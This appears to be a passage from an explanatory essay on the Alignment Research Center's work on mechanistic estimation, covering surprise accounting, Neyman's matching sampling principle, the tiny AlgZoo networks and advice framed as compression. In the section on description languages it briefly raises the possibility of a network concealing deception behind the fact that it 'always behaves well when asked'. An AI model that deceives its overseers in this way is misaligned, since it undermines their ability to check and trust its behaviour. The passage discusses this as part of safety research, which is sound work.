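The first two give the same result for Hilton's circuit. By default, a gate and its counterpart have four equally probable combinations of types. Learning that they differ leaves two, which doubles the probability of the actual combination and so gains 1 bit. Writing "different" instead of "same" also takes 1 bit.

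Counting the bits in an explanation and measuring its information gain give different results for two neurons with correlation r. If the explanation is a list of yes-or-no instructions about which correlations to track, each instruction takes 1 bit whatever the value of r. For Gaussian activations, the information gain is ½ log₂(1/(1 − r²)) bits per input, which is 0.32 when r = 0.6 and 2.8 when r = 0.99. Information gain also depends on the basis. It is 0 in the two-neuron example with diagonal axes, because the presumption of independence is already correct along those axes.

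Description length depends on the code. For m quantities, the instructions about which correlations to track form an m × m grid, which takes 65,536 bits for 256 neurons. But a designer could build an estimator with a single switch that tracks either every correlation or none, and the instruction to track them all would then take 1 bit. The designer could also add a switch that means "use the measured answer", which would explain Hilton's circuit completely in 1 bit. Müller's universal machine with the one-bit program relies on the same trick.

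The number of operations is harder to manipulate this way, because tracking every correlation takes the same amount of computation however someone asks for it. This number also includes the operations the estimator performs by default. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to add operations to the remaining bits of surprise.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned its attention from the price of explanations to the accuracy of the estimates they support. Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, sets out its new goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some estimator can do at least as well as random sampling if it gets suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice may be no longer than the network's own list of parameters. For any number of samples N, the estimator must

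- take no longer than about N runs of the network;
- have a mean squared error no larger than someone would get by averaging N random outputs;
- be "mechanistic".

Neyman has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an estimator has tested 100 of the 256 inputs to Hilton's circuit, found that all give TRUE, and has no other information. Sampling would give an estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE 100% of the time. A mechanistic estimator would give each of the other 156 inputs a 50% chance of producing TRUE, for an estimate of 178/256, or about 70%.

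Carnap's m-dagger would give the same answer. Its inability to generalise does less harm here, because the estimator can also examine the gates and prove from their pattern that the answer is 100%.

The principle as stated has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. Neyman closes it by giving the network an extra input, the context, which works like a question about the network. The estimator must do well on average over randomly chosen contexts, and short advice can't contain the answers to all of them. This also deals with the switch that means "use the measured answer".

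Scoring estimates by their error removes much of the dependence on description. Nobody has to specify what else a gate might have been, and rewriting the advice in another code doesn't change the error of a given estimate. Accuracy also limits how much rewriting a network can change the estimate, because two estimates that are both close to the truth must be close to each other. The gate-by-gate method gave some very inaccurate estimates for rewritten versions of the three-input circuit. An estimator that met Neyman's standard could not make such large errors on most circuits when N is large.

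A comment on the *ARC progress update* uses rewriting to strengthen the principle. If a cleverer sampling method is treated as a new network with the same average output, the principle implies that a mechanistic estimator can match that method too.

Even the scoring still depends partly on representation. Adding a useless copy of a network to itself doubles its running time, so the estimator gets twice as much time. The choice of random contexts also determines which questions count as typical.

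### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center still uses surprise accounting to judge whether it fully understands a network. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) defines full understanding as total surprise as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. AlgZoo is a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

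The smallest network in the case study has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. It compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other, and the multipliers differ between six regions of the input space. The researchers explained its accuracy with about 40 bits.

| What they checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
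| Which multiplier is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That the multipliers are equal to within 1 part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 |

Before these checks, they rescaled the neurons so that each input weight was 1 or −1. The rescaling doesn't change what the network computes. It adds no bits to the total, because it would apply whatever the parameters were. Two networks that differ only in the scale of their neurons therefore get the same total.

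But the count of 22 bits depends on a choice of scale. It comes from assuming that the relative difference between two multipliers was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who assumed the same of the squares of the multipliers would find agreement to within only about 1 part in 2¹⁰ and count 20 bits. This is the cube factory problem again, although here it changes the total by only 2 bits out of 40.

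The explanation did very well on the other measure. It gave the network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000 after a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

As of January 2026, the largest network that researchers at the Alignment Research Center more or less understood had 32 parameters. They could not check each region of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the bits of surprise would soon exceed the bits in the weights. In a network with 432 parameters, they found neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest when one number is left out, but they could not use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy well. They would regard even matching random sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

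### What goes into the advice

The Center has had the most success with random problems, where the estimator needs no advice. These include wide random networks, as well as the random logic formulas and grids of numbers in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. For trained networks, someone has to choose a language for the advice.

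Neyman gives the example of a circuit that by default should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 random samples. Suppose the circuit has 100 inputs but only the first ten matter, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice only needs to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can then try every combination of them.

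Advice that picks out ten of 100 inputs takes about 44 bits. If we scramble the inputs so that each original input is an XOR of many new ones, the advice has to describe ten XORs, which takes about 1,000 bits if we list the inputs to each. A circuit that undid the scrambling would probably need more parameters too, which would raise the limit on the advice, so a longer description is not always a problem. But what counts as simple structure still depends on how we encode the inputs.

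The Alignment Research Center's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. In the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer suggests using ideas such as sophistication. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of which the string is a typical member. For Hilton's circuit, the set might be all circuits whose lower half is the negation of the upper half. Winer admits that these ideas are half-baked and that the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

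A related proposal treats trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but the Alignment Research Center points out that a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a hard-to-reverse function. The useful structure might then be in the scrambled values, and a compression of the original weights could miss it.

A set or distribution of this kind is a reference class. Hilton chose his by hand to count the surprise in an explanation, whereas the new one would be part of the explanation, and the estimates would test it. This is an improvement, because a badly chosen reference class should lead to measurable errors. But people can measure errors directly only where sampling works, and the Center most wants estimates of failures too rare to sample. Two reference classes could fit every available measurement and still give different estimates of those failures, just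 as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald examined before t.

Christiano described the current plan in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical post by the former Center researcher David Matolcsi. For a network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that helps with typical questions. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of advice. However, n depends on the language used to state the question, and a question about grue emeralds is shorter in a language that already has the word "grue".

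The choice of description language also matters when a network learns from real data. Christiano wants to start from the simplest facts about the data that are enough to explain the network's performance, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". He doesn't want the estimator to treat "this network always behaves well when asked" as another basic fact, because that could conceal deception. His safeguard is that this fact is about as complicated as the network, but that is true only if describing the fact requires describing the whole network. An estimator that already has the weights could refer to them in a few bits, so the rules for counting bits would have to prevent this.

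In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now the Center's executive director, describes its work as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than an even chance. If the bets fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

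Neyman's 2025 update came closest to a test with advice when it considered a network with two layers of weights, the first random and the second trained. The advice was the coefficients of a polynomial approximation of the network, written in a form suited to Gaussian inputs. The researchers had worked out how to supply these coefficients, but not how to compute an estimate from them quickly enough.
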